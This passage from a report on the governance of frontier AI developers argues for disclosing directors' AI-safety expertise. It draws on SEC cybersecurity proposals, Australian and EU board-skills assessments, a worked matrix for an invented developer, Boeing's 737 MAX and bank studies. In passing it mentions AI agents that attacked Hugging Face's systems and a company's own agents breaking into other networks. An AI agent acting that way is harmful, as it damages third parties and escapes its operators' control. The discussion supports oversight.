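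A frontier developer's safety tests are more like financial accounts in this respect. The company runs the tests and can sell the model if it passes. The people who report the results to the board may be honest, as most finance chiefs are, but they work for executives who have a large stake in the results. So even someone who thinks the SEC was right about cybersecurity has good reason to want an expert on the board of an AI developer.

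A federal rule for AI experts seems unlikely, however, while the SEC is cutting back its disclosure requirements.

### Deference to the expert

Debevoise worries that other directors will defer too much to a designated AI expert, and this concern applies equally to cybersecurity. The SEC's draft addressed the legal side by leaving the other directors' duties unchanged, but a rule can't stop them from leaving the technical papers to the expert. Debevoise thinks all directors should have at least basic AI literacy. That would help, and a board can have an expert as well.

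The objection also depends on directors thinking for themselves when they have no expert among them, but they seem more likely to defer to the executive presenting the results. If they are going to defer to somebody, they would do better to choose a colleague who doesn't report to the chief executive.

At an AI developer, nearly everything on the board's agenda concerns AI, so directors can't easily leave the subject to one expert. But deferring to one expert is also more dangerous there, because two competent machine-learning researchers may disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, whereas two competent security specialists would probably agree on whether a bank's backups are adequate. A board that relies on one researcher may adopt that person's answer to an open question without noticing. The practical remedy is to appoint two experts who are likely to disagree.

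### The shortage of candidates

Debevoise points out that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a public company's director. The same objection was stronger against the cybersecurity proposal because it would have covered every listed company. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, according to A&O Shearman. If each wanted a security expert on its board, and each expert sat on two boards, companies would need about 2,350 experts.

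Far fewer companies build frontier AI. The twelve developers whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored would need only 24 specialists to have two each. Recruitment would still be hard, because the field is much smaller and many of its specialists would have conflicts of interest. But a company worth a trillion dollars can usually overcome that kind of difficulty if it wants to.

Some of the shortage may also come from what boards look for in new directors. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked about 600 directors of US public companies what mattered in their next candidate. Of those who answered, 81 per cent rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important, while only 27 per cent said the same of specialised expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity or AI. Yet among directors who thought at least one colleague should leave the board, 39 per cent gave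 insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Directors seem to notice a lack of expertise more after an appointment than before it. A candidate who fits in easily may also be less inclined to ask, for example, why testers spent only two days on a dangerous result.

The SEC asked whether naming experts would deter them from serving on boards. It might deter a few, even with the protection from liability. But someone who doesn't want the public to know that they are responsible for judging a model's safety is probably wrong for the job.

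### Room for other skills

Board seats are limited, so a specialist may take one from someone with wider experience. Debevoise warns that appointing an AI expert could prompt questions about why the board has no expert in cybersecurity, politics or the environment. If a retailer appointed an expert in response to every such question, it would end up with a dozen specialists in single risks and no one able to judge the business as a whole.

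This argument depends on AI being one risk among many, but at a frontier developer most of the other risks also involve its models. A cybersecurity failure may be the company's own AI agents breaking into someone else's network, and a political crisis may begin with something a model helped a user do. Knowing how to test models is therefore no more a niche skill for a director of such a company than medical training is for a director of a hospital.

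The objection is stronger for a small board. Anthropic has seven directors, so two safety specialists would fill more than a quarter of the seats, and the company also needs people who understand finance and government. A company could respond by looking for directors with more than one relevant skill. It could also disclose the skills of the whole board, as Australian companies do, so that investors can see which skills an appointment added and which the board gave up for it.

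### Recruiting for the label

A disclosure rule can also encourage companies to appoint people who look like experts. Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2022) summarises the dissent of Commissioner Hester Peirce, who accepted that the SEC should make sure investors get the information they need. But she thought requirements this detailed resembled a list of expectations about how companies should run their security, which would put companies under pressure to have something to report for each item.

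A comment letter from NACD, the US association of company directors, suggests that she had a point. NACD was willing to accept a phase-in for smaller companies if the SEC kept safeguards such as the safe harbour and flexible definitions. Otherwise, it wanted smaller companies exempted. It argued for a phase-in because some firms would first need to establish the expertise. Item 407(j) only required companies to disclose any expertise they had, so NACD seems to have expected that companies would feel obliged to recruit.

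Such a rule is partly meant to create that pressure, but a company can relieve it easily. A director could take a short course, and the certificate would count towards expertise under the SEC's second criterion.

This problem would probably be worse for AI safety than for cybersecurity, which has established jobs and qualifications. Few people have spent even ten years testing language models for dangerous capabilities, and no professional body certifies them. A developer could call a venture capitalist an AI expert without saying anything false. The best defence is the other half of the SEC's proposal, which would have required companies to describe the expertise fully. Investors reading a proxy statement would then see if a director's expertise came from a four-day course in AI governance, which a tick under "AI" would hide.

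The SEC also asked whether the disclosure might weaken a company's defences, presumably because attackers could infer that a company with no expert was an easy target. But an attacker can probably learn much more by scanning the company's network than by reading about its directors. The equivalent worry about AI is weaker still, because someone who wants a model's help in making a pathogen gains nothing from knowing that no director is a biologist.

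### What companies disclosed without a rule

Large companies now mention directors' cybersecurity expertise far more often than they used to, although the SEC never required it. The accounting firm EY has tracked these disclosures in the filings of Fortune 100 companies since 2018. The table shows percentages of companies, with even years taken from EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures* (2024), which covered 79 companies, and odd years from its *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), which covered 80.

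| Year | Expertise the board seeks | In at least one director's biography | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 | 34 | 42 |
| 2019 | 27 | 46 | 53 |
| 2020 | 35 | 49 | 61 |
| 2021 | 43 | 59 | 70 |
| 2022 | 51 | 56 | 68 |
| 2023 | 62 | 66 | 78 |
| 2024 | 72 | 71 | 85 |
| 2025 | 73 | 74 | 86 |

The proposal's effect is hard to see in these numbers. The share of companies listing cybersecurity as a skill they seek had been rising by 8 percentage points a year before the SEC's proposal. It rose by 11 points in 2023, while the proposal was pending, and by 10 in 2024, after the SEC had dropped it. With about 80 companies in each sample, the difference between 8 and 11 points is two or three companies. Investors, insurers and a run of well-publicised attacks may have mattered more than the SEC.

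Companies' disclosures about management changed faster than those about directors' expertise. The share identifying at least one manager who briefs the board on cybersecurity rose from 56 per cent in 2023 to 89 per cent in 2025, closing three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. The share disclosing directors' expertise in either form rose from 78 to 86 per cent, closing just over a third of the gap. This may be because the final rules covered managers and not directors, or companies may simply have written more about cybersecurity once they had to write a section on it. The share that reported rehearsing for an attack also rose, from 13 to 58 per cent, although the rules did not specifically ask about rehearsals.

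An investor can't tell from any of this how many directors understand security. EY counts a company if cybersecurity is mentioned in one director's biography or on a list of skills the board wants, so a former head of a national security agency and a director with a weekend certificate count equally. Amazon would presumably still qualify after Keith Alexander's departure from its board. The count can also be too low because, as EY notes, a company that doesn't voluntarily disclose something may still be doing it.

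EY's figures for AI show that disclosure can rise without any change in who sits on the board. In 2025, 44 per cent of the companies mentioned AI as a skill they sought or in a director's biography, up from 26 per cent in 2024. Most of the companies that added AI experience to biographies did so for directors they already had. Some of those directors may have learned about AI during the year, while others may already have had experience that the company hadn't mentioned. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics.

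In EY's report, 86 per cent of companies disclosed cybersecurity expertise either as a skill they sought or in a director's biography, and 74 per cent disclosed it in a biography. The difference, which EY doesn't report, suggests that about 12 per cent, or roughly ten companies, sought the skill but credited no director with it. The same subtraction for AI gives 9 per cent, or about seven companies. These companies may have come close to publicly admitting a gap, or they may have copied a list of desirable skills from a template and written their biographies carelessly. An investor would have to read all the proxy statements to find out which.

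## Australian and European methods for finding gaps in a whole board

Investors in American companies have to infer what a board lacks from biographies and lists of desirable skills. Since 2014, the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) corporate governance code has recommended a more direct method, which is for listed companies to publish a skills matrix for the whole board. Bank supervisors in Australia and the European Union also look for gaps in boards, but they don't publish most of what they find.

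### What Recommendation 2.2 asks for

The ASX Corporate Governance Council's *Corporate Governance Principles and Recommendations* (2019), the edition in force, recommends that a listed company publish a matrix of the skills its board "currently has or is looking to achieve in its membership" (Recommendation 2.2).

The "or" weakens the recommendation considerably, because a company may list the skills its board has, the skills it wants, or both. A gap is the difference between the two lists, so a company that publishes only one follows the recommendation without revealing any gap.

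Under the code's "if not, why not" approach, a company may reject a recommendation if it explains why and says what it does instead. The Council wants these explanations to be reasonably detailed, and warns that investors will learn little from a company that merely calls a recommendation inappropriate for its size.

The Council prescribes no format. A company that lists its board's current skills can do so for the board as a whole rather than director by director, and can leave out commercially sensitive information. The Council says it would be "helpful" for a company to explain what it means by each skill and what a director must have done to be credited with it. That advice is in the commentary, so a company can ignore it without giving a reason.

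In the code, the Council also wants every director to have a basic understanding of accounting, though it accepts that their skill will differ. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's Federal Court held that each director must read the company's financial statements carefully and consider whether they fit with what the director knows of its affairs. Debevoise recommends a similar minimum for AI, with basic AI literacy for all directors.

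### What the published matrices show

Biggins, Hall and Watkins (2026), in *Board Skills in Focus*, reviewed five years of matrices from the ASX50, roughly the 50 largest companies on the exchange. The three lawyers found three styles. For a board of nine, a row on cybersecurity might look like this in each:

- **Collective:** "Cybersecurity" appears on a list of the board's skills, with no numbers.
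- **Binary:** "Cybersecurity: 4 of 9 directors".
- **Graded:** "Cybersecurity: 1 high, 3 practised, 5 awareness".

The third style is the most informative, because it distinguishes a board with one specialist and three people with some experience from a board with four specialists. Its share of the ASX50 has grown every year since the 2021 financial year. But companies don't grade on a common scale, so an investor can't assume that "practised" at one company means the same as "substantial" at another. The most common set of terms, the one in the example above, appears in only 23 per cent of the graded matrices.

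The matrices list between eight and 27 skills, with an average of 11. None of the ASX50 mentioned AI in a matrix for the 2021 financial year, and eight companies (16 per cent) did so for 2025. They usually included it in a broader skill such as "technology and innovation", much as Amazon does in its proxy statement. The number of companies mentioning cybersecurity rose from nine to 31 over the same period. The membership of the ASX50 changes from year to year, so some of the increase may come from different companies joining the index.

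Boards can list more skills without changing their directors. Joe Longo, then chair of the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), said in a speech cited by Biggins and colleagues that about 70 per cent of listed companies' directors had backgrounds in law, finance or general management. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), which trains and represents directors, concedes in *How to build a skills matrix* that the quality of the published information "varies considerably".

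### The attempt to strengthen it

In February 2024 the ASX Corporate Governance Council tried to fix two of these weaknesses. Its *Background paper and consultation questions* (2024) proposed that companies disclose the skills their boards had, the skills they were looking for, and how they checked that directors had the relevant skills. Research by the Council's members had found that investors cared about how companies defined a skill and how they decided that a director had it.

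The draft's commentary went further and called it "better practice" to publish the skills of individual directors. The AICD, itself a member of the Council, objected strongly to this. Its submission, AICD's *ASX Corporate Governance Principles & Recommendations 5th Edition Consultation Draft* (2024), raised worries like Debevoise's about singling out one expert and recruiting narrow specialists. It also gave three other reasons:

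- Outsiders might rank directors by their scores without looking at how the company had set them.
- Matrices leave out qualities that are hard to measure, such as an innovative mindset or skill with people.
- After a failure such as a cyberattack, critics might single out the directors with high scores in that field.

The worry about rankings is the strongest of these objections, since a 3 from a strict assessor may reflect more skill than a 5 from a lenient one. The last is weaker, because a former head of a security agency will face questions after a breach whether or not a matrix exists, as everyone can read the biography. The AICD also doubted that publishing skills by director could be better practice when only 7 per cent of the 300 largest listed companies did it. But a rare practice can still be good, and the Council was presumably trying to make this one more common.

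The Council abandoned the whole revision a year later. The ASX Corporate Governance Council (2025) announced on 20 February that its 19 member organisations had not reached the broad consensus needed for any change. According to Mallesons' *Where to for the ASX Corporate Governance Principles?*, whose author represented the Law Council of Australia on the ASX Council, a "material minority" of members would not approve a second draft.

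Board skills were certainly contentious. The AICD said its members had reacted most strongly to the proposals on board skills and to the level of detail in general. But the skills matrix can't be blamed alone, because the draft also dealt with directors' diversity, breaches of codes of conduct and much else, and the Council didn't say which proposals had divided its members. An expert panel that reviewed the process afterwards put part of the blame on the Council's design. The ASX Corporate Governance Council Review Panel's *Panel Report* (2025) concluded that the Council was large and that its members had acted as representatives of their organisations, which seemed to have made agreement harder.

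The exchange then took over the code, with advice from a small group under Philip Lowe, a former governor of Australia's central bank. ASX's *Draft 5th Edition Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that under the new draft, published in July 2026, companies would no longer have to disclose a matrix or say why they hadn't. Boards would decide which skills they collectively need and assess whether they have them. The company would then disclose how the board made the assessment and what the outcome was.

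| What the company would disclose | 2019 edition, in force | 2024 draft, abandoned | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills the board has | This or the next row | Yes | As part of the outcome |
| Skills the board seeks | This or the previous row | Yes | Only in the explanatory notes |
| How the board assessed its skills | No | Yes | Yes |
| The outcome of the assessment | No | No | Yes |

The new draft could produce better disclosure than the matrix did, because an assessment has to start from what the company needs. A matrix can show that six directors know about technology, but not whether the board needed eight. According to the accompanying notes, a company should also explain how it will address the gaps it finds.

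But companies don't have to report against those notes. A board could probably satisfy the recommendation itself by writing that the chair leads a review every year and that the latest one found an appropriate mix of skills. Investors would learn less from that than from a graded matrix. AICD's *ASX releases draft 5th edition Corporate Governance Principles & Recommendations* describes the draft as a move away from the earlier, more contentious proposal. Lowe's group aimed to make its recommendations to the exchange's board by the end of 2026. If the exchange adopts the draft's timetable, the new edition will apply to financial years starting on or after 1 July 2027.

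### Whether target skills give too much away

Some companies have a good reason to keep a target skill secret. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI developer from the first section, secretly plans to sell a model that diagnoses heart disease. Its board wants a director who has taken medical devices through regulatory approval. If Larkfield published that, any competitor could guess its plan. The 2019 code lets a company leave out a skill it wants for an unannounced move into a new field.

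The exemption doesn't cover the skills that matter most for AI risk. Every frontier developer needs people who understand machine learning, safety testing and security, whatever products it plans, so a competitor would learn nothing about Larkfield's products from knowing that it wanted a director with experience of safety testing.

Such a disclosure does reveal weakness, because a board that says it is looking for a safety specialist has more or less admitted that it doesn't have enough of them. The usual reply is that the company can describe the board as a whole, so that no director is publicly identified as the one who doesn't understand the models. Even the AICD, which objected to individual scores, supported disclosing both current and target skills if companies could do it collectively and leave out sensitive plans.

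Collective disclosure protects the directors better than it protects the company, which still has to admit the gap. The company's lawyers may worry about this admission, particularly after *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 judgment in ASIC's case against former directors and officers of a listed company. The court looked closely at what the company had published about its governance. Biggins and colleagues warn that courts may come to judge directors against what their company has said about their skills.

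This gives companies a reason to write less, but it seems a better reason to write accurately. If a board claims "deep expertise in AI safety" and then misses an obvious flaw in a test report, its opponents can quote the claim against it. A board has a decent defence if it admitted the gap, hired advisers and started recruiting. Admitting the gap and then doing nothing about it for three years would be dangerous, and shareholders would presumably want to know if a board had done that.

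### Assessments that go to a supervisor

Banks have to show regulators, not just shareholders, that their boards are competent. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In March 2025, APRA's *Governance Review* listed directors' skills among the main weaknesses in the firms it supervises. An earlier review of mutual banks, which are owned by their customers, had found that almost half of their boards had at most one director with contemporary industry experience.

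According to *Raising the bar*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, APRA found that the firms it regulates could define the skills they needed vaguely or narrowly, and might rely too heavily on directors' self-assessments. *APRA governance reform proposals released*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, adds that some regulated firms found gaps but did nothing to close them, whether through training or new appointments.

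APRA published a draft standard in June 2026 that would make a skills matrix compulsory for the firms it supervises. As Biggins and colleagues describe it, the matrix would need clear criteria and a measurable, verifiable rating scale. The board would also have to show how it was addressing any present or future gap. Under APRA's *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026), larger firms would need an outside expert to assess the board's performance every three years, and every firm would check each year whether its matrix was still appropriate. APRA planned to complete the standard in late 2026 and expected it to take effect in early 2028.

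A supervisor can do more about a gap than an investor can. If a firm won't deal with a governance problem, APRA can supervise it more closely, make it hold more capital or, in the end, direct it to remove a director.

The European Union has a more developed version of this system. Its banking law requires the members of a bank's board to have enough knowledge, skill and experience between them to understand the bank's business and its main risks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinate national supervisors, call this "collective suitability". Their joint guidelines of 2021 treat it separately from the question of whether each director is fit for the job. In outline, a bank proceeds like this:

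1. It works out which skills its business model, strategy and risks require.
2. It records what each member of the board knows, using either a template matrix attached to the guidelines or a suitable method of its own.
3. It compares the two. It does this separately for the executives and for the directors who supervise them, because the supervising directors must be able to challenge the executives' decisions.
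4. It deals with any gap by training directors, moving responsibilities between them, replacing someone or recruiting. It also has to tell its supervisor about serious shortcomings.

The guidelines also call for enough members with knowledge of each area to discuss it, so a board with only one member who knows an area would not meet that standard.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and assesses the people they appoint to their boards. It considers each person's record and what they would add to the board. It can approve an appointment, with or without a condition such as further training, or refuse it. Each supervised bank remains responsible for finding the gaps in its board, but it has to discuss them with supervisors who can compare its board with those of dozens of similar banks.

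Collective suitability allows directors to know different things. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires every member of a financial firm's board to keep up enough knowledge and skill to understand and assess the firm's information technology risks, and to train regularly, so directors can't leave the subject to one expert colleague. DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and wouldn't apply to an AI developer's board unless the developer also became a financial firm.

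The public sees little of this. European banks publish some information about their directors' knowledge and skills, but the assessment of what the board lacks goes to the supervisor. APRA's draft also emphasises what a firm can show APRA. The Australian Shareholders' Association (2025) told APRA that it wanted the matrix made public and that it considered directors' self-assessments insufficient.

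Keeping an assessment confidential can help when there is a supervisor to read it. A bank may be franker with a supervisor than with its depositors, who might panic, and the supervisor can demand the evidence behind a score. No supervisor checks whether an AI developer's directors understand AI, so if the developer doesn't publish its assessment, nobody outside the company will see it.

### A worked matrix

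Give Larkfield a board of seven. A and B are executives, and C to G are independent directors. The board decides that it needs three skills and scores every director on each, from 0 to 3:

- 0 means no relevant knowledge.
- 1 means that the director can follow a briefing.
- 2 means that the director can read a full technical report unaided and notice what is missing. This counts as competent.
- 3 means that the director has done the work professionally at a senior level.

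| Skill | A (exec.) | B (exec.) | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety evaluation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averages would be a poor way to summarise this table. The seven scores for safety evaluation average 1, but Larkfield would get the same average if all seven directors had taken a short course and none could read a test report.

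Counting competent directors works better, and it helps to count them three times:

| Skill | Whole board | Independent directors | Independent directors after the competent one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety evaluation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The whole-board count shows which skills the directors have as a group. By this measure, Larkfield's board is strongest in safety evaluation and weakest in security, so it would look for a security expert if it used only this count.

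Without the executives, A and B, machine learning falls from two to zero and safety evaluation falls from three to one, level with security. The board's main job in a release decision is to check A and B's work, which they can't do for themselves. If the executives say that a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, no independent director can tell whether the training method makes that plausible. European banks make roughly this comparison when they assess their supervising directors separately.

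The last column shows how easily the board could lose its remaining expertise. If C resigned, no independent director could judge a safety test, although A and B would still understand one. Losing D would be worse in one respect, because Larkfield would then have no director, independent or not, who was competent in security. Machine learning stays at zero because no independent director is competent in it.

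To get every number in the last column up to one, Larkfield needs two competent independent directors for each skill, or six places in the matrix. C and D fill two of them. Two new directors could fill the other four if one is competent in both machine learning and safety evaluation, and the other in both machine learning and security. A board that looked only at the first column would probably have appointed just one new director.

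### What the board could publish

Larkfield could turn all this into a statement of about 150 words:

> Larkfield has seven directors, five of them independent. In November an outside assessor scored each director on three skills that we consider essential. Two directors are competent in machine learning, three in safety evaluation and one in security. Of the independent directors, none is competent in machine learning, one is competent in safety evaluation and another in security. If either of those two left, no independent director would be competent in that person's field. We are therefore looking for two more independent directors, both competent in machine learning, one also in safety evaluation and the other also in security. We aim to nominate them by June. Until then, a laboratory that the independent directors have chosen will advise them on every major safety report. We will publish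 our scoring criteria with this statement, repeat the assessment every year and report the result.

The statement gives the board's target skills, the reason for them and a date after which shareholders can complain, without naming anyone or revealing product plans. It would satisfy both the abandoned Australian draft and the current one.

Collective disclosure only partly hides which director has which skill. Larkfield also publishes biographies, so readers will easily work out that the only security expert is the director who used to run a security company. On a board of seven, collective disclosure mostly spares E, F and G from having a row of zeros published beside their names. That protection is still useful, because they may be excellent at finance, law or running a company, which this matrix doesn't cover.

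Four of Larkfield's seven directors are competent in at least one of the three skills, so the company could also have truthfully announced that "a majority of our directors have expertise in AI, safety or security". This much more flattering statement would have hidden every gap in the table.

### Self-scoring, vague categories and old skills

A skills matrix depends on its scores, which directors often supply themselves. The figures in the AICD's own *Board Composition and Skills Matrix* (2023) are the numbers of non-executive directors who rated their own experience as "expert" or "substantial". The institute rightly discloses this, because many readers would otherwise assume that somebody had checked the ratings.

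At Larkfield, C has a 2 for safety evaluation. If C chose that score and a stricter assessor would have given a 1, the number of competent independent directors would fall from one to zero. C could have chosen too high a score without being dishonest. Someone who has sat through twenty briefings on safety tests may sincerely feel able to judge one, and people who know little about a subject find it hard to see how much they are missing.

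An outside assessor would help, and the code already suggests that boards consider using one for their performance reviews. The assessor could do more than interview directors. Larkfield could take an old test report with a known flaw, remove the conclusion, and ask each director what questions it raises. A director who notices that the testers never tried to get round the model's refusals would score a 2. An hour's exercise seems a small thing to ask of directors who would be approving the release of models based on such reports, though some would find it insulting.

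Definitions can also be too broad. AICD's *Board Composition and Skills Matrix* (2025) defines "substantial" as considerable experience at a senior or professional level "and/or tertiary qualifications". Read literally, this means a degree is enough. A director who studied computing in 1985 and then spent a career in property could qualify under the "technology and innovation" category. This definition is probably adequate for the institute, which is a membership body, but an AI developer needs a stricter one.

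The Governance Institute of Australia's guide *Creating and disclosing a board skills matrix* (2021) advises against copying another company's list of skills, because companies in different industries need different boards. This is good advice for most companies, but less so for frontier AI developers, which face many of the same dangers. A few standard rows in their matrices, such as testing for biological risks or containing AI agents, would let outsiders compare their boards, and each company could add rows of its own.

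Even an accurate score goes out of date. APRA complained that too few directors of the mutual banks had *contemporary* experience, and banking changes more slowly than AI. Someone who stopped testing models in 2023 worked mainly on chatbots that answered questions. By the summer of 2026, developers also had to contain agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. C's knowledge of fair test design would still be useful, but C might not think to ask whether the agents could reach the internet.

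APRA's draft includes a default limit of 12 years on non-executive directors' terms, which would be far too long to keep technical knowledge fresh at an AI developer. A much shorter limit would cause a different problem, because directors need time to learn how a company works and which executives to believe. Larkfield would do better to keep C and repeat the scoring every year. It could record when each expert last did hands-on work and lower the scores of those who hadn't kept up. If C dropped to a 1, the board would have to start looking for another safety specialist while C was still there to help choose one.

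## Boeing and the banks: whether expert boards prevented harm

Scoring directors is worthwhile only if boards with more competent directors prevent more harm. Nobody can test that on AI developers yet, because there are few of them and their boards keep changing. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Boeing's board had few people who knew about aircraft, but a bigger problem was that it had no regular way of learning that a plane was dangerous. At American banks before the 2008 crisis, directors with financial expertise seem to have supported more risk-taking.

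### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The model had larger engines than its predecessor, and their position tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor prone to false readings, and in both crashes the software repeatedly forced the plane towards the ground.

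Boeing's shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's ruling in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) gives a detailed account of what the board did. She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she drew her facts from the shareholders' complaint and the documents behind it. Boeing had handed over more than 44,000 internal documents, but the allegations never went to trial.

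The board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about the choice of engine, the schedule and the penalties in customers' contracts. They then gave the chief executive authority over the rest of the programme, without requiring him to come back to them.

An aerospace engineer on the board might well have asked about the engines at the 2011 vote, but could not have asked about the MCAS software, because Boeing turned to software only later, after aerodynamic fixes had failed. In 2016, during flight tests, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also activate at low speeds. Nothing required management to tell the board about that change, so the engineer would have had to raise the subject again, five years after the vote, to catch it.

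No board committee was responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but it never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Employees' safety concerns went to an internal review group that had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Some complaints like his reached senior executives, but none reached the board.

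Even the first crash did little to change this. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, took a week to contact the directors about it, and told them the fleet was safe. He later blamed the flight crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two or three years. The board first discussed the crash on a call that Muilenburg described as optional. In February 2019, it decided to put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished. The second plane crashed two weeks later.

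Zurn let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had set up no system for reporting on airplane safety and had ignored a warning sign. Neither claim depends on how much the directors knew about aircraft. Aerospace engineers on the board could have been sued in the same way if they had never asked for a safety report. With a safety committee and monthly reports, even a board of bankers would have had a much better defence, whether or not it understood the reports.

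But Boeing's choice of directors probably made things worse. Zurn notes that many seats went to "political insiders or executives with financial expertise", and Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* calls the lack of aerospace and safety backgrounds a shortcoming. Directors who had worked on aircraft might have found it strange that nobody ever briefed them on safety.

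Arthur Collins, who had come from the medical device maker Medtronic, made the clearest call for change. Five days after the second crash, he proposed giving a whole board meeting to quality. He wrote that at Medtronic he had opened every board meeting with product quality and safety, before any discussion of money. By contrast, Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, sent Muilenburg an article and pointed out a comment that suggested the pilots were to blame. But Giambastiani later chaired the board's new committee on aircraft policies, and was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions.

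Two directors' emails are weak evidence, but they suggest that experience of overseeing dangerous products can matter as much as knowing how a particular product works. That would count in favour of Vas Narasimhan, the drug company executive on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. But Collins was on Boeing's board before either crash, and Boeing could not benefit from the Medtronic routine until he proposed it.

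### The settlement and the door plug

The two sides agreed to settle in November 2021. Insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, less fees and expenses, and the directors would pay nothing, according to HeraldNet's *Insurers for several current and former Boeing board members will pay millions*. Boeing also accepted changes to its governance, which the shareholders' lawyers describe in Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. The main ones were:

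- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or overseeing product safety, and have at least three such directors in all.
- The chief executive could no longer also chair the board.
- The heads of aerospace safety and compliance would have to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created in August 2019.
- An ombudsperson would take employees' safety concerns for five years.

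Only the first of these adds expertise, and its standard is loose. The three directors need "knowledge, experience and/or expertise" in any of the listed fields, so someone who had overseen product safety at a food company could presumably qualify. The required reports seem more valuable because they would have given even the old board a chance to learn about MCAS.

By January 2022, eight of the 13 directors who served at the time of the crashes were due to have left, and Boeing had added six new ones. Air Freight News reported that Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, whose pension fund led the case, hoped the reforms would protect "Boeing and the flying public against future tragedy". The court approved the settlement in February 2022.

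In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. It blamed Boeing for not giving its workers there adequate training, guidance and oversight.

The accident shows that three qualified directors and a safety committee were not enough to make the factory safe. The new directors may still have helped, since inspecting bolts is not a director's job and nobody knows how many accidents the changes prevented. A director with manufacturing experience could have asked how Boeing made sure that workers refitted every part they removed. The lawsuit had already given directors good reason to ask by making public several employees' warnings about pressure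 and chaos on the 737 production line. The directors had this information by 2022, but it is harder to say what they did with it.

### Financial experts and the 2008 crisis

Boeing is a single company, and the same accidents might have happened under a different board. Researchers can compare hundreds of banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that financial expertise among banks' independent directors was associated with more risk before the 2008 crisis and worse performance during it. This is at odds with a common view after the crisis, that bank directors who didn't understand finance were to blame.

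In an earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), Minton, Taillard and Williamson used data from 2003 to 2008 on American banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The sample ranged from 193 to 322 firms a year. Financial experts made up 22 per cent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 per cent in 2008, and about a quarter of the firms had no independent financial expert.

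Share prices in the sample fell by an average of 40 per cent over 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in a board's share of experts was associated with a further fall of about 5 per cent. When the researchers also accounted for each bank's property lending and funding, this link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks.

Large banks with more experts also had lower capital ratios. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before anybody else has to. To see why a director might want less of it, compare two banks that each hold $100 of assets, leaving aside interest and other costs:

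| Change in the value of the assets | Shareholders' return with $10 of capital | Shareholders' return with $5 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $3 | +30% | +60% |
| Loss of $3 | −30% | −60% |
| Loss of $8 | −80% | −100%, and others lose $3 |

The second bank does twice as well in a good year. In a very bad year, its shareholders lose everything they put in, but the last $3 of losses falls on depositors, other creditors or the government. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders has a reason to favour the thinner cushion. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout strengthen that reason by making the bank's lenders worry less about its risks.

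Another explanation, which Minton and colleagues offered in 2011, is that experts may accept complicated investments because they are familiar with them. A retired teacher on a bank's board might refuse to approve a product she can't understand, while a former trader who sold something similar for years might approve it quickly. But expertise can also restrain risk, because the former trader is more likely to notice a bad deal. Which effect is stronger depends on the directors' goals as well as their knowledge.

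The study can't show that the experts caused the losses. A bank that already wanted to take risks might have recruited financiers to help, and it might have done worse without them. The researchers looked for one version of the first possibility, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts who will approve whatever he wants, and found no evidence for it.

Minton and colleagues also define an expert very broadly, as anybody who had worked in a financial institution, run a company's finances, invested professionally or taught business at a university. Only 12 per cent of the experts were commercial bankers. So the study mostly shows what happened when banks had directors who knew about finance, and shows much less about directors who knew how banks fail. A rival study that counted directors' years of banking experience reached very different results, which Minton and colleagues attribute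 to its sample, controls and definition of expertise.

European evidence is just as divided. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards had higher risk and performed no better. Pressure from stock-market investors is an unlikely explanation because these banks belong to their members. The researchers suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. But Mateus found that, among 72 listed European banks, those that performed better in the crisis had more banking experts as supervisory directors.

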